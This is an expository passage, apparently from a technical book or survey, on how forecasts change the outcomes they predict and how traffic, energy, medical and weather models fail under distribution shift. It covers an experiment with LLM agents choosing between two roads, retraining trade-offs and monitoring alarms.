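The 1954 argument requires the outcome to respond continuously to the forecast, and the retraining theorem requires the response to be gentle. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes both requirements for forecasts that affect only the outcome. The method repeatedly makes a forecast, observes the result and corrects itself, then chooses at random among the forecasting rules it used along the way. The random choice matters because, if the response jumps, there may be no single forecast that comes true. After $n$ rounds the calibration error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, even when the researcher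 tests it separately for many groups.

Perdomo also shows that such a forecast can be the worst one available. Suppose that when the forecast probability of a traffic jam is $p$, the true probability is $p + 0.01$ if $p$ is at most 0.5 and $p - 0.01$ if it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average, since jams will occur about half the time. But the mean squared error will be 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5 for a fair coin toss. A forecast of 0 is followed by a jam 1% of the time, so its mean squared error is 0.01.

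A forecast of 1 also has an error of 0.01, but it leads to a jam 99% of the time. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer the forecast that almost always leaves the road clear. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the difference between learning and steering. If $\phi$ is the model now in use, the performative risk of a new model is

$$PR(\theta) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

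A forecaster can lower the first term by describing current behaviour better, and the second by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A loss based only on accuracy does not measure whether that behaviour is also better for them.

### Fifty agents and one warning

People and AI agents often guess how others will react to a forecast. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with the same two roads and travel-time formula. In the main experiment, 50 agents ran on one small GPT model without extended reasoning. Each agent chose a road every round and was shown its own choices and travel times from the previous five rounds. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with 60 rounds per run.

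| Daily message | Average travel time, minutes | Agents who changed roads each round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 66% |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 | – |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 | 7% |

Without a message, nearly all the agents switched roads every morning, like the commuters with $k = 1.5$. If each agent had flipped its own coin to choose a road, the average travel time would have been 60.8 minutes, slightly shorter than with even the best message.

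The warning had the opposite effect from no message but led to almost the same delay. About 96% of the agents stayed on one road because, judging by the reasons they gave, they expected the others to leave it. The warning therefore prevented the rush it predicted. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes and could have cut that to 26.4 by being the only one to switch. Few switched, and all ten groups were still crowded onto one road after 100 rounds.

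Ezaki and colleagues also replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times halfway through some runs. Almost all the agents moved to the empty road at once and congested it, but travel times then fell to 67–74 minutes. Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, where the unwarned agents received travel times, the average travel time was 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. The agents' road choices roughly explain this result. About 70% of agents who saw travel times chose the less crowded road, compared with 4% of those who were warned, so a group with 30% warned should split almost evenly between the two roads.

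It is less clear how far this extends to other models. The warning also raised the averages for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only by about 3 and 5 minutes. Letting the original model reason before answering reduced its average under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But more reasoning does not reliably fix the problem, since the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, stayed on one road even with the tip alone and averaged 92 minutes. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the second-guessing.

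### People on the same roads

Twelve groups of 20 people played the game for a bonus that rose as their travel time fell. They averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, about what they would have averaged by choosing roads with coin flips. Individual choices were far from random, though. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and most kept the same habit throughout the session. These differences may have kept the roads balanced, since a shared message can't move everyone the same way if people interpret it differently, but the experiment wasn't designed to isolate that cause.

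The researchers then mixed people with agents in 24 groups of 20, all with the tip and warning.

| Agents | People | Agents' average, minutes | People's average, minutes | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 66.5 | 57.2 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 5 | 80.2 | 43.5 | 71.0 |

With 15 agents, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The share of their choices that followed the tip rose from 62% in the early rounds to 95% in the last ten. They learned this with little idea of how many players were AI. On average, they guessed about two thirds, whether the true share was a quarter or three quarters.

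If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents' road takes 80 minutes and the people's takes 40. No other choice would give the people a lower average, so their 43.5 minutes was close to the best they could get. They could not prevent the agents' long trips, because five people are too few to fill the second road. The whole group averaged 71 minutes, compared with 96 for an all-agent group, but the agents' average was 37 minutes longer than the people's. If the agents were choosing routes for clients, the clients would have the longer trips. Real networks have more than two roads, and the roads are rarely identical, so this gap is a poor estimate of the gap in an actual city.

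### Late information

Players in the game chose once per round and saw an up-to-date result. On real roads, cars leave continuously, and the travel times that guide them are out of date because an app needs time to measure traffic and a driver may not reach the busy stretch until later in the trip.

Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, model two identical roads on which travel time rises with the number of cars. Drivers see travel times that are $\tau$ old and tend to choose the faster road. Let $\delta$ be the number of cars on one road above its equilibrium, with an equal shortfall on the other. For small imbalances, their equations reduce to

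$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -a\,\delta(t) - b\,\delta(t-\tau)$$

The number $a$ measures how much faster cars leave a slightly fuller road, which happens at once. The number $b$ measures how strongly new arrivals avoid the road that was fuller a time $\tau$ ago. If $b$ is no larger than $a$, the imbalance dies out whatever the delay. Otherwise it dies out only if

$$\tau < \frac{\arccos(-a/b)}{\sqrt{b^2-a^2}}$$

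With a longer delay, drivers keep joining a road after it has become the slower one. The swings grow until one road jams, and then drivers divert to the other and jam that too.

Suppose each road takes 5 minutes when empty. The table shows the condition applied to the paper's travel-time curve when drivers respond weakly or strongly to the app.

| Traffic, as a share of capacity | Drivers who still take a road shown as 5 minutes slower | Longest safe delay |
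|---|---|---|
| 85% | 27% | 28 minutes |
| 97% | 27% | 12 minutes |
| 85% | 2% | 4 minutes |

Krall and colleagues use the weaker response throughout, and with it only very stale information causes problems. The last row is more worrying because drivers who let an app choose for them behave more like the 2%.

The share of drivers who use the app matters in the same way. If a share $f$ sees the travel times and the rest choose at random, $b$ becomes $fb$. In the first row of the table, $a$ is 61% of $b$, so no delay can destabilise the roads if at most 61% of drivers are informed. Krall and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of a five-by-five street grid. With old information, the grid's capacity was highest when only some drivers received it, but with nearly current information, informing fewer drivers always reduced capacity. Showing travel times averaged over a longer period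 also helped when delays were long, but did harm when they were short, because an average includes old information.

Fast rerouting can also cause oscillations. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, model drivers who can change route at every junction as congestion changes. They show that traffic on two parallel highways can then oscillate indefinitely, and they propose stabilising it by limiting how often apps update their advice. This is compatible with the advice to keep information fresh, because fresh measurements shorten $\tau$, while slower updates to the recommended route weaken the drivers' combined response.

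### A steady state with a queue outside

*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models drivers who respond to current travel times. Traffic in this model always settles instead of oscillating, but it can settle into a bad state in which cars queue to enter a full short route while a longer route has room.

Let $\Phi$ be the number of cars arriving per hour and $F_1$ the capacity of the short route. Drivers without the app split between the routes in fixed shares $r_1$ and $r_2$. If app users always take the faster route, and the short route stays faster even when full, a queue forms once the share of app users exceeds

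$$\alpha = \frac{F_1 - \Phi r_1}{\Phi r_2}$$

Suppose 2,000 cars arrive per hour, the short route can take 1,000, and 40% of drivers without the app choose it by habit. If the app sends all its users to the short route, that route exceeds its capacity once more than $(1{,}000 - 800)/1{,}200$, or about 17%, of drivers use the app. If 30% use it, 1,160 cars an hour head for the short route and the queue grows by 160 cars an hour, although the longer route has plenty of spare capacity.

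The result depends on what the app measures. In this model, travel times cover only the routes themselves, so the queue at the entrance never makes the short route look slower. An app that included the wait would eventually send drivers to the other route. The sensors in Ingolstadt had the same gap, since they missed cars queuing out of range.

### Fewer roads, and who gains

Navigation apps can also concentrate traffic by giving many drivers the same answer. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated traffic in three Italian cities with routes from Google Maps, Bing, Mapbox and TomTom. The study raised the share of drivers who followed one service from 0 to 100% and counted the road segments that at least one car used. The table gives results for heavy traffic.

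| City | Fall in road segments used at full adoption | CO2 emissions compared with no adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% | About 27% lower at 70–80% adoption, then rising |
| Milan | 3.8–6.9% | 19–22% lower at full adoption with Google and TomTom; about 12% lower at best with Bing and Mapbox |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% | 3.3% lower on average at the best adoption rates; up to 9.1% higher beyond them |

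The number of road segments in use rose slightly as adoption grew to roughly 25–50%, then fell as more drivers with similar trips received identical routes. TomTom's eco-routing followed much the same pattern as the other services, so choosing a low-emission route for each car doesn't ensure low emissions across the city.

Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes based on historical conditions, so the services couldn't divert anyone around the simulated jams that their own routes caused. Live rerouting might spread the cars more evenly or produce the oscillations described above. The comparison drivers also followed routes with deliberate random imperfections, which cover more streets. The findings are therefore better evidence about identical advice than about a live forecast that reacts to its own effects.

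Even so, emissions fell at most adoption rates in Florence and Milan, which is evidence against the view that navigation apps simply make traffic worse. A Google team reports a benefit to users in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021). They simulated Salt Lake City on a December day in 2020. They set the share of cars using navigation equal to Google Maps' share of trips, and gave those cars the fastest route based on travel times updated every ten minutes. Those cars saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions. Among cars whose route changed, the time saving was 12.5%.

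These figures cover only the rerouted cars, so they don't show whether other drivers gained or lost. Traffic was also light because of the pandemic. Arora and colleagues expect larger savings in heavier traffic, but the delay models suggest that heavy traffic is also where a shared response is most likely to go wrong. Settling this requires field evidence such as Google's ten-city rerouting trial. For now, live navigation seems to help its users when they are a minority or the roads have spare capacity, and the gain per user seems to shrink as more drivers get the same advice.

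### Accurate and harmful

The traffic forecasts above tend to make themselves wrong, and the errors at least show that there is a problem. Other forecasts bring about what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One predicts which discharged patients will soon return, so that staff can follow up and prevent it. If the follow-up works, the patient stays home and the forecast looks wrong. The other predicts which patients will die. If doctors respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the forecast, which then looks right.

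For the second case, Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a model can harm patients while still separating those who live from those who die as well as it did before doctors used it. In an invented example, half of a hospital's cancer patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. Doctors used to give every patient a harsh treatment, and a model learned each group's one-year survival rate from those records. Doctors now use the model to spare patients the treatment if their predicted chance of surviving a year is below 50%.

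| | Fast-growing tumours | Slow-growing tumours | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival when everyone is treated, and the model's forecast | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Survival after doctors start using the model | 10% | 70% | 40% |

The treatment was helping the patients with fast-growing tumours most, and they no longer receive it. Yet the model's score on a standard measure of discrimination rises from 0.65 to 0.81, because the group with the worse forecast now does even worse. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

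A calibration check would catch the problem at first, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 10% survive. But the hospital might conclude that the model is out of date and retrain it. The new model predicts 10% and 70% survival for the two groups, doctors continue to withhold treatment from the first, and survival matches the forecasts. This model is performatively stable and, under squared error, also performatively optimal. Its performative risk is 0.15, whereas any model that led doctors to treat the first group would have a risk of at least 0.23, because survival in that group would be harder to predict.

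Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has been useless for their decisions. Among patients given the same forecast, the same share survives as before, so acting on the forecast has changed nothing on average. Steady calibration is therefore closer to a sign of failure in a model meant to improve treatment, although hospitals often treat it as a sign that the model is safe to keep using.

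To find out how a forecast affects outcomes, the hospital has to treat the forecast as an action. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that estimating this effect requires a record of the forecasts as well as the patients and outcomes. Even that record may not be enough, because a model that always gives the same forecast for the same kind of patient leaves no overlap, as with the ramp meter. Random variation in the forecasts can solve this problem. Sorting forecasts into a few broad categories can also solve it under further assumptions, because patients just either side of a boundary are nearly alike but receive different forecasts.

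Random errors in a survival forecast would be hard to justify to a patient. A hospital could instead choose at random which doctors see the forecast. In the example, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive if their doctors didn't see it, compared with 10% if their doctors did.

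## Changes in the world after training

When a council closes a bridge, an employer lets its staff work from home, or a detector under the road breaks, new data will differ from the training data, even though neither the controller nor its forecasts caused the change. The harm depends on which part of the model relied on the old conditions, and average error is often a poor guide to that.

### What breaks, and whether the error shows it

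A typical traffic forecasting model learns the usual daily pattern at each sensor and how readings at one sensor help predict readings at another. It also needs correct live readings.

| Change | What breaks | Does average error reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| New demand pattern, such as remote working | The usual daily pattern, at many sensors | Usually, within days |
| Altered network, such as a closed bridge | The learned links between nearby sensors | Barely, if the change is local |
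| Failed sensor | The input to its own forecast and its neighbours' | Often not, and the error may even fall |
| Extreme absent from the record | The extrapolation beyond past data | Not beforehand, and hardly in a yearly average |

Suppose a city forecasts traffic at 200 sensors, with an average error of 10 vehicles at each. A bridge closure then triples the error at four of them. The citywide average rises only to 10.4, which could easily pass for ordinary variation between weeks, but the traffic signals near the bridge now rely on very poor forecasts.

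A failed sensor can be hard to notice. *RiskTraf* (Wang and Liu, 2026) mentions road detectors that get stuck on or off. A detector stuck off reports zero cars. Once engineers refit the model, it forecasts zero cars there, so the recorded error is zero. The citywide average error falls even though cars at that detector are waiting for a green light.

Filling gaps in the data can create the same illusion. In *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic*, Yin, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier version of their California archive that filled missing values with the previous reading, the next reading or zero. Nobody could tell a missing record from an empty road, and filling from the next reading leaked information from the future. They rebuilt the test data with a separate marker for each missing value.

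Comparing flow, speed and occupancy (the share of time a car is over the detector) can expose some faults. In widely used datasets, Wang and Liu found records with a positive speed when no cars had passed. But the relation between these quantities changes with traffic. In a jam, slow cars stay over the detector longer, so the same flow comes with a higher occupancy. A check tuned to free-flowing traffic would therefore wrongly report a fault at every rush hour.

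### How a forecaster comes to depend on its sensors

Many traffic forecasters are graph neural networks, which treat sensors as points joined by weighted links and combine each sensor's readings with those of linked sensors. The links can come from a road map. Many newer models learn them instead, by giving every sensor its own list of adjustable numbers, called an embedding or node identity. Graph WaveNet, a widely used model, stores these numbers in two tables, $E_1$ and $E_2$, and computes the links as

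$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\text{ReLU}(E_1E_2^\top)\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and softmax scales each row to add up to one. Each entry of $A$ sets how much weight one sensor's readings get in the calculation for another.

The numbers a traffic model learns for each sensor reflect whatever set that sensor's traffic apart during the training months, such as a nearby hospital or an early rush hour. This improves accuracy, but the numbers aren't tied to any lasting feature of the road. If the hospital moves, they still encode the old traffic, and a sensor installed after training has no learned numbers.

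A forecasting model can depend on the particular sensors it was trained on, and this becomes clear when it is moved to another city. *Transferable, Time-Parallel Graph Dynamics via Space-Time Factorization* (2026) used models trained on Los Angeles traffic speeds to forecast speeds in the San Francisco Bay Area without retraining. A graph model with sensor-specific embeddings had an error 55.9% above the reference for the Bay Area, compared with 16.8% for a graph model without them. The two models differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that sensor-specific embeddings hurt accuracy in a new city more than the graph does.

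### The same sensors a year later

The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that most traffic benchmarks use training and test data from one fixed period, so they don't measure how a model's accuracy changes over time after training. In *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models on the same dates in the training year and the following year. The table shows the mean absolute error of STID, a simple neural network that uses sensor identities, and of the same network without them.

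| Data | With identities, training year | With identities, next year | Without, training year | Without, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow, California | 14.27 | 36.76 | 16.07 | 16.23 |
| Traffic speed, New York | 4.65 | 6.19 | 5.26 | 4.47 |
| Pedestrians, Zurich | 27.85 | 38.54 | 33.36 | 36.39 |
| Bicycle hire, Chicago | 1.30 | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| Taxi trips, Chicago | 13.73 | 19.74 | 16.47 | 22.22 |
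| Calls to city services, New York | 2.09 | 2.61 | 2.19 | 2.69 |

Identities reduced the error in all six datasets in the training year. A year later, they increased it in three and still reduced it, sometimes only slightly, in the other three. Testing only within the training year would therefore have missed the increases. The comparisons for four datasets, all except California and taxi, run from 2019 to 2020, so they reflect the pandemic as much as ordinary ageing.

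The same team's *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years* (2024) tested Graph WaveNet in four California districts. A year later, its error was 12% higher in one district and 140% higher in another. The team attributes the increase to changed relations between sensors, because a model that processed each sensor's history separately stayed accurate. The change in error doesn't depend on a model's age alone. On New York traffic speeds, a model trained in 2019 had an error of 6.79 in 2020, 7.41 in 2021 and 5.99 in 2022.

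The size of the California loss is uncertain because the team's two papers report next-year errors of 25.4 and 34.9 for the same model and almost the same data. A change in the order of the sensor list the following year would also make models that use sensor identities fail and leave the others unaffected. An engineer who sees this pattern should check the order of the list before concluding that the city has changed.

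*EvoST* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses in accuracy over a longer period. It compared five-year-old models with models trained in the target year, applying the same continuous correction from recent errors to all of them. The old models' errors were 18.0% higher for STAEFormer, a large model with detailed identities, 9.1% higher for Graph WaveNet and 4.5% higher for STID. Without the correction, the gaps would probably have been larger.

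Some models remain accurate after conditions change. In *Reconstructing hourly traffic on every street of a capital* (2026), a model trained on Paris data estimated traffic at hidden counters from the readings of visible ones. Without retraining, its relative error was slightly above the 2022–2025 range for the same months in January and February 2026, and within that range from March to August, even though only 1,376 of the 1,579 counters were still reporting. This task is easier than forecasting, because the other counters' live readings already reflect any general rise or fall in traffic.

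An average over all sensors can also hide poor forecasts at new ones. *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* compared seven methods of updating a model in nine California districts. One method had a higher overall error than another in every district, but it had the lowest error on newly added sensors in six districts. A city that has just put sensors on a new road might reasonably prefer that method.

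### Electricity demand under lockdown

In spring 2020, governments closed workplaces within days. The International Energy Agency reported that electricity demand fell by 20% or more during full lockdowns in several countries. Demand forecasts rely heavily on the weather and the calendar, neither of which reflected the closures. Demand on a mild Tuesday in April was lower than on similar days before the lockdowns. This conditional shift quickly showed up in ordinary error scores because it affected the whole grid.

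Forecast error was only part of the operators' problem. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, put the cost of balancing the country's grid in spring and summer 2020 at £718 million, 39% more than the operator had expected. Because demand was so low, wind and solar power supplied a larger share of it, and the operator had to pay some generators to reduce output and others to keep running so that the grid stayed stable. A perfect forecast would have helped the operator prepare, but most of these payments would still have been necessary.

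### The Texas storm of February 2021

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, assumed a peak demand of 67,208 megawatts in its most extreme scenario for that winter. It later estimated that demand during the storm would have reached 76,819 megawatts, about 9,600 megawatts higher, if it had not cut customers off.

The loss of supply was much larger. A joint inquiry by the regulators FERC and NERC found that an average of 34,000 megawatts of expected generation was unavailable for more than two days. It attributed 44% of unplanned generator failures across Texas and neighbouring regions to freezing and 31% to fuel problems. ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. Improving the demand forecast the day before could not have kept the power stations from freezing, but a better seasonal forecast might have strengthened the case for protecting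 them from cold, particularly if it had treated high demand and generator failures as likely to occur together.

The storm also made the demand data misleading, because the meters measured the electricity people received, not what they would have used. The bicycle logs had a similar problem, since they omitted customers who found no bicycle. A model retrained on the raw meter data could predict that demand falls in extreme cold.

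### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm their plan. The blackout caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited for answers.

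Suppose staff can answer 10 requests for help from cars each minute and normally receive 2. If a blackout raises requests to 20 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 30 minutes. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem, because it depends on how many cars need help at the same time. The number of requests changed, and the failure was in the staffing behind the cars rather than in a forecast. This account comes from the company, and the dark signals would have slowed traffic even without its cars.

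### Cyclones missing from the record

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI weather model, FourCastNet, performs on extremes missing from its training data. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest categories. They then tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

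The version trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate on global weather as the version trained with them, so the usual scores did not reveal that it could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. Hassanzadeh said that it predicted a storm, but only a Category 2. Versions trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin still had some skill at forecasting them there, which suggests that a model can apply what it learned from strong storms elsewhere.

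The error matters to a grid operator or a port because the resulting forecast looks ordinary. Category 2 winds reach at most 110 miles per hour, and Category 5 winds start at 157. The force of wind grows with the square of its speed, so even the weakest Category 5 storm pushes on a pylon at least twice as hard as the strongest Category 2. An operator should ask how strong the worst comparable storms in the training data were, both in its own region and elsewhere, and compare the AI forecast with one from a physics-based model. Physics-based models also make errors in intense storms, but the equations they solve still apply there. The experiment covers one model, though the researchers expect similar limits in others that learn the same way.

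### Retraining: stale data or scarce data

The obvious response to a shift is to retrain on recent data. A long window of data includes outdated conditions, while a short one gives noisy estimates. Suppose traffic at eight o'clock on Tuesdays rises by 5 cars each week, with random variation of 20 cars from week to week. An engineer forecasts next Tuesday's underlying level by averaging the last $w$ Tuesdays. The average lags behind by $2.5(w+1)$ cars, so its expected squared error is

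$$\big(2.5(w+1)\big)^2 + \frac{400}{w}$$

| Weeks averaged | Error from stale data | Error from scarce data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 400 | 425 |
| 3 | 100 | 133 | 233 |
| 8 | 506 | 50 | 556 |
| 26 | 4,556 | 15 | 4,572 |

A three-week training window is best here. The best window is shorter when drift is faster and longer when the data are noisier. After a sudden change, such as a bridge closure, only data from the weeks since the change are useful, however few there are.

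An engineer can reduce this trade-off by keeping the parts of a model that remain valid and refitting the rest. Yin and colleagues updated five-year-old STAEFormer models with about a week of recent data in their main test, which covered six California districts and two target years.

| Part updated | Error above a model trained in the target year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.7% |
| Output layer | 14.8% |
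| A small learned addition to the inputs | 13.0% |
| A new model, trained only on the recent week | 12.3% |
| Weights shared by all sensors | 7.8% |
| Sensor identities | 2.5% |
| The whole model | 1.8% |

The old model was trained on outdated data, and the new one was trained on too little data. Refitting only the identities nearly solved both problems, which suggests that the way traffic behaves in general had changed little while the patterns at individual sensors had changed a lot. The identities make up about 70% of this model's parameters, and refitting them took only slightly less computing time than refitting everything.

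New sensors need a different starting identity. Yin and colleagues collected about five hours of readings from each new sensor, then gave it the average identity of the five established sensors with the most similar readings. Errors at new sensors were 11.5% above those of a model trained in the target year, and later refitting all identities reduced the gap to 3.6%. Choosing the five sensors by road connections was barely better than using the average identity of all sensors.

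Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) report better results from adjusting the inputs. In *Efficient Prompt Learning for Traffic Forecasting*, they freeze the model and train a small network that edits its inputs, updating less than 2% of the parameters. They report average accuracy gains of 3–6% over existing methods. Their network is more elaborate than the input addition in the table, so their results don't directly conflict with the table's.

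Retraining on recent data cannot teach a model about events missing from those data. A week of calm weather provides no information about storms, and a short training window may exclude data from the most recent storm.

### Reversible normalisation

A model can also adapt to a new level of traffic without any retraining. Reversible normalisation does this in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the recent readings, $\mu$, and divide by their standard deviation, $s$.
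2. Forecast the normalised series, giving $\hat z$.
3. Convert back with $\hat y = \mu + s\hat z$.

Suppose a road carries an average of 600 cars an hour with a standard deviation of 50, and remote working halves both. When the same unchanged model forecasts one standard deviation above the average, its forecast is 325 cars an hour instead of 650.

The method corrects for shifts in level and spread, but it can also remove information the model needs. If each road can carry 650 cars an hour, the busy road is about to jam and the quiet one isn't, but the two look identical after the first step. The method also can't correct for a change in the shape of the day, such as a rush hour that starts earlier.

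Hu, Gauthier and Naima (2026), in *Reversible Residual Normalization Alleviates Spatio-Temporal Distribution Shift*, point out two further weaknesses. Normalising each sensor separately erases real differences between a major junction and a suburban road, and dividing by $s$ becomes unstable when readings barely vary, as they might at night. Their transformation is still reversible, but it uses the road graph and sets a minimum for the divisor. They report consistent improvements across several datasets and forecasting models.

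### Calibration while the model runs

Traffic forecasters soon learn whether they were right, so a small correction can keep learning from their errors while the main model stays fixed. Chen and Liang (2025), in *Learning with Calibration*, split each sensor's forecast into waves of different frequencies. A wave has an amplitude $A$, its height, and a phase $P$, its timing. The calibrator changes them to

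$$A' = A(1+\lambda_A), \qquad P' = P + \lambda_P$$

and adds the waves back together. If peaks have become 10% lower, $\lambda_A$ should move towards −0.1. Whenever all the outcomes for an earlier forecast are known, the calibrator takes one small step in the direction that would have reduced that forecast's error.

Most gains were below 2% on six standard datasets, but one model's error fell by 32.6% on an energy dataset whose patterns had shifted drastically. Yin and colleagues use a separate linear correction for each sensor, based on the forecast and recent readings. Together with refreshed identities, this correction reduced the error of models trained in the same year by 7.2%, 10.7% and 22.0% on three networks, and it accounted for most of each gain. On the first network, however, it raised the average percentage error from 21.66% to 22.52%, so the improvement there depended on the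 error measure.

Calibration works best on errors that persist. An hour-long forecast made at 8:00 can't be fully scored until 9:00. If a crash at 8:00 clears by 8:45, the calibrator may start correcting for it only after it has cleared.

### Borrowing from similar days

When conditions recur, as school holidays do, the model can use retrieval, which means looking up what happened last time. *When to Trust Memory* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores past readings together with what followed them. It makes one forecast by finding the past periods most like the present, then adjusting and averaging their outcomes. It makes a second forecast mainly from current readings and blends the two, giving the first more weight when the match is close and the past outcomes agree.

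Agreement among past cases matters because similar mornings can end differently. Suppose ten past mornings match today's, and by nine o'clock the queue had cleared on five of them and reached 40 cars on the other five. A forecast of the average, 20 cars, would be wrong every time. Lv and colleagues tested this on energy data, using only the third of cases with the closest matches.

| Spread of past outcomes | Error using past outcomes | Error using current readings | Weight on past outcomes | Error of the blend |
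|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.38 | 1.52 | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| Medium | 1.60 | 1.57 | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| High | 1.92 | 1.83 | 0.38 | 1.78 |

The blend reduced the error by 11% on the energy data and 7% on California traffic, compared with the best of eight other probabilistic methods. On river data its error was 8.73, against 8.95 for *STRAP* (2025), an earlier retrieval method, and 8.85 for the best existing method designed for distribution shift. Its advantage over methods built for the same problem is therefore small.

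Retrieval fails when the record contains nothing similar, as when France first locked down. Italy had locked down earlier, so David Obst, Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude (2021) used the change in Italian electricity demand to anticipate the change in France. Combining this with a continuously updated model significantly reduced forecast errors.

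## Detecting unreliable forecasts and limiting the damage

The controller keeps acting on bad forecasts until retraining or recalibration takes effect. In the meantime, an alarm can warn the operators, and cautious planning or a simpler controller can limit the damage from a wrong forecast.

### Inputs, errors or decisions

An alarm can monitor the model's inputs, its forecast errors or the controller's performance. An input alarm can miss a conditional shift, such as one caused by roadworks, but evidence of the shift starts to appear in the forecast errors as soon as a queue clears more slowly than forecast. An input alarm can also go off while the forecasts are still accurate, for example during a covariate shift such as the long queues before Christmas.

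| Alarm on | Earliest warning | What it can miss | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | When unusual readings arrive | A new relation between ordinary inputs and outcomes | Frequent, because many changes do no harm |
| Forecast errors | When outcomes arrive and errors add up | Wrong forecasts for actions the controller never takes | Some, because many errors leave the decision unchanged |
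| Cost of decisions | When the consequences appear | A loss that was there from the start, as in Boettiger's fishery | Some, because costs also rise for reasons unrelated to the model |

With enough data, an input test detects differences too small to matter. If the queue length has a standard deviation of 20 cars, a change of 0.3 cars in the average is highly statistically significant in a comparison of 100,000 old readings with 100,000 new ones. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every input test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered to operations.

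Error alarms are simple and need few resources, but *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) points out that errors may rise only after the shift has happened, so the warning comes late, especially when the change is gradual. The delay also depends on the task, because the outcome is known within minutes for a traffic forecast but may take 30 to 180 days for a fraud prediction.

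An alarm that monitors decisions usually has to rely on the controller's actual performance, such as waiting time, because nobody observes how the best alternative would have performed. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) uses performance measures that a robot's sensors can record, such as how close a drone comes to an obstacle, so that harmless changes in the surroundings don't trigger the alarm. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) compares a controller's recent behaviour with 35 days of acceptable operation. The behaviour crossed the alarm threshold when demand moved well outside the range used to fit the model, and also when a fault made the applied temperature one degree lower than the controller had requested. An alarm on demand readings alone would have missed the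 fault.

### A test that engineers can check at any time

An ordinary significance test run once allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. If an engineer runs it on fresh data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 79%, a problem that testing by betting avoids.

Suppose that in normal conditions a forecast is wrong by more than five cars in 10% of periods. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that large errors have become more common. Each large error multiplies the stake by 4, and every other result multiplies it by 2/3. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

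$$0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 1$$

so the gambler can't expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake $M_t$ ever reaches a high level:

$$P\left(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time } t\right) \le \alpha$$

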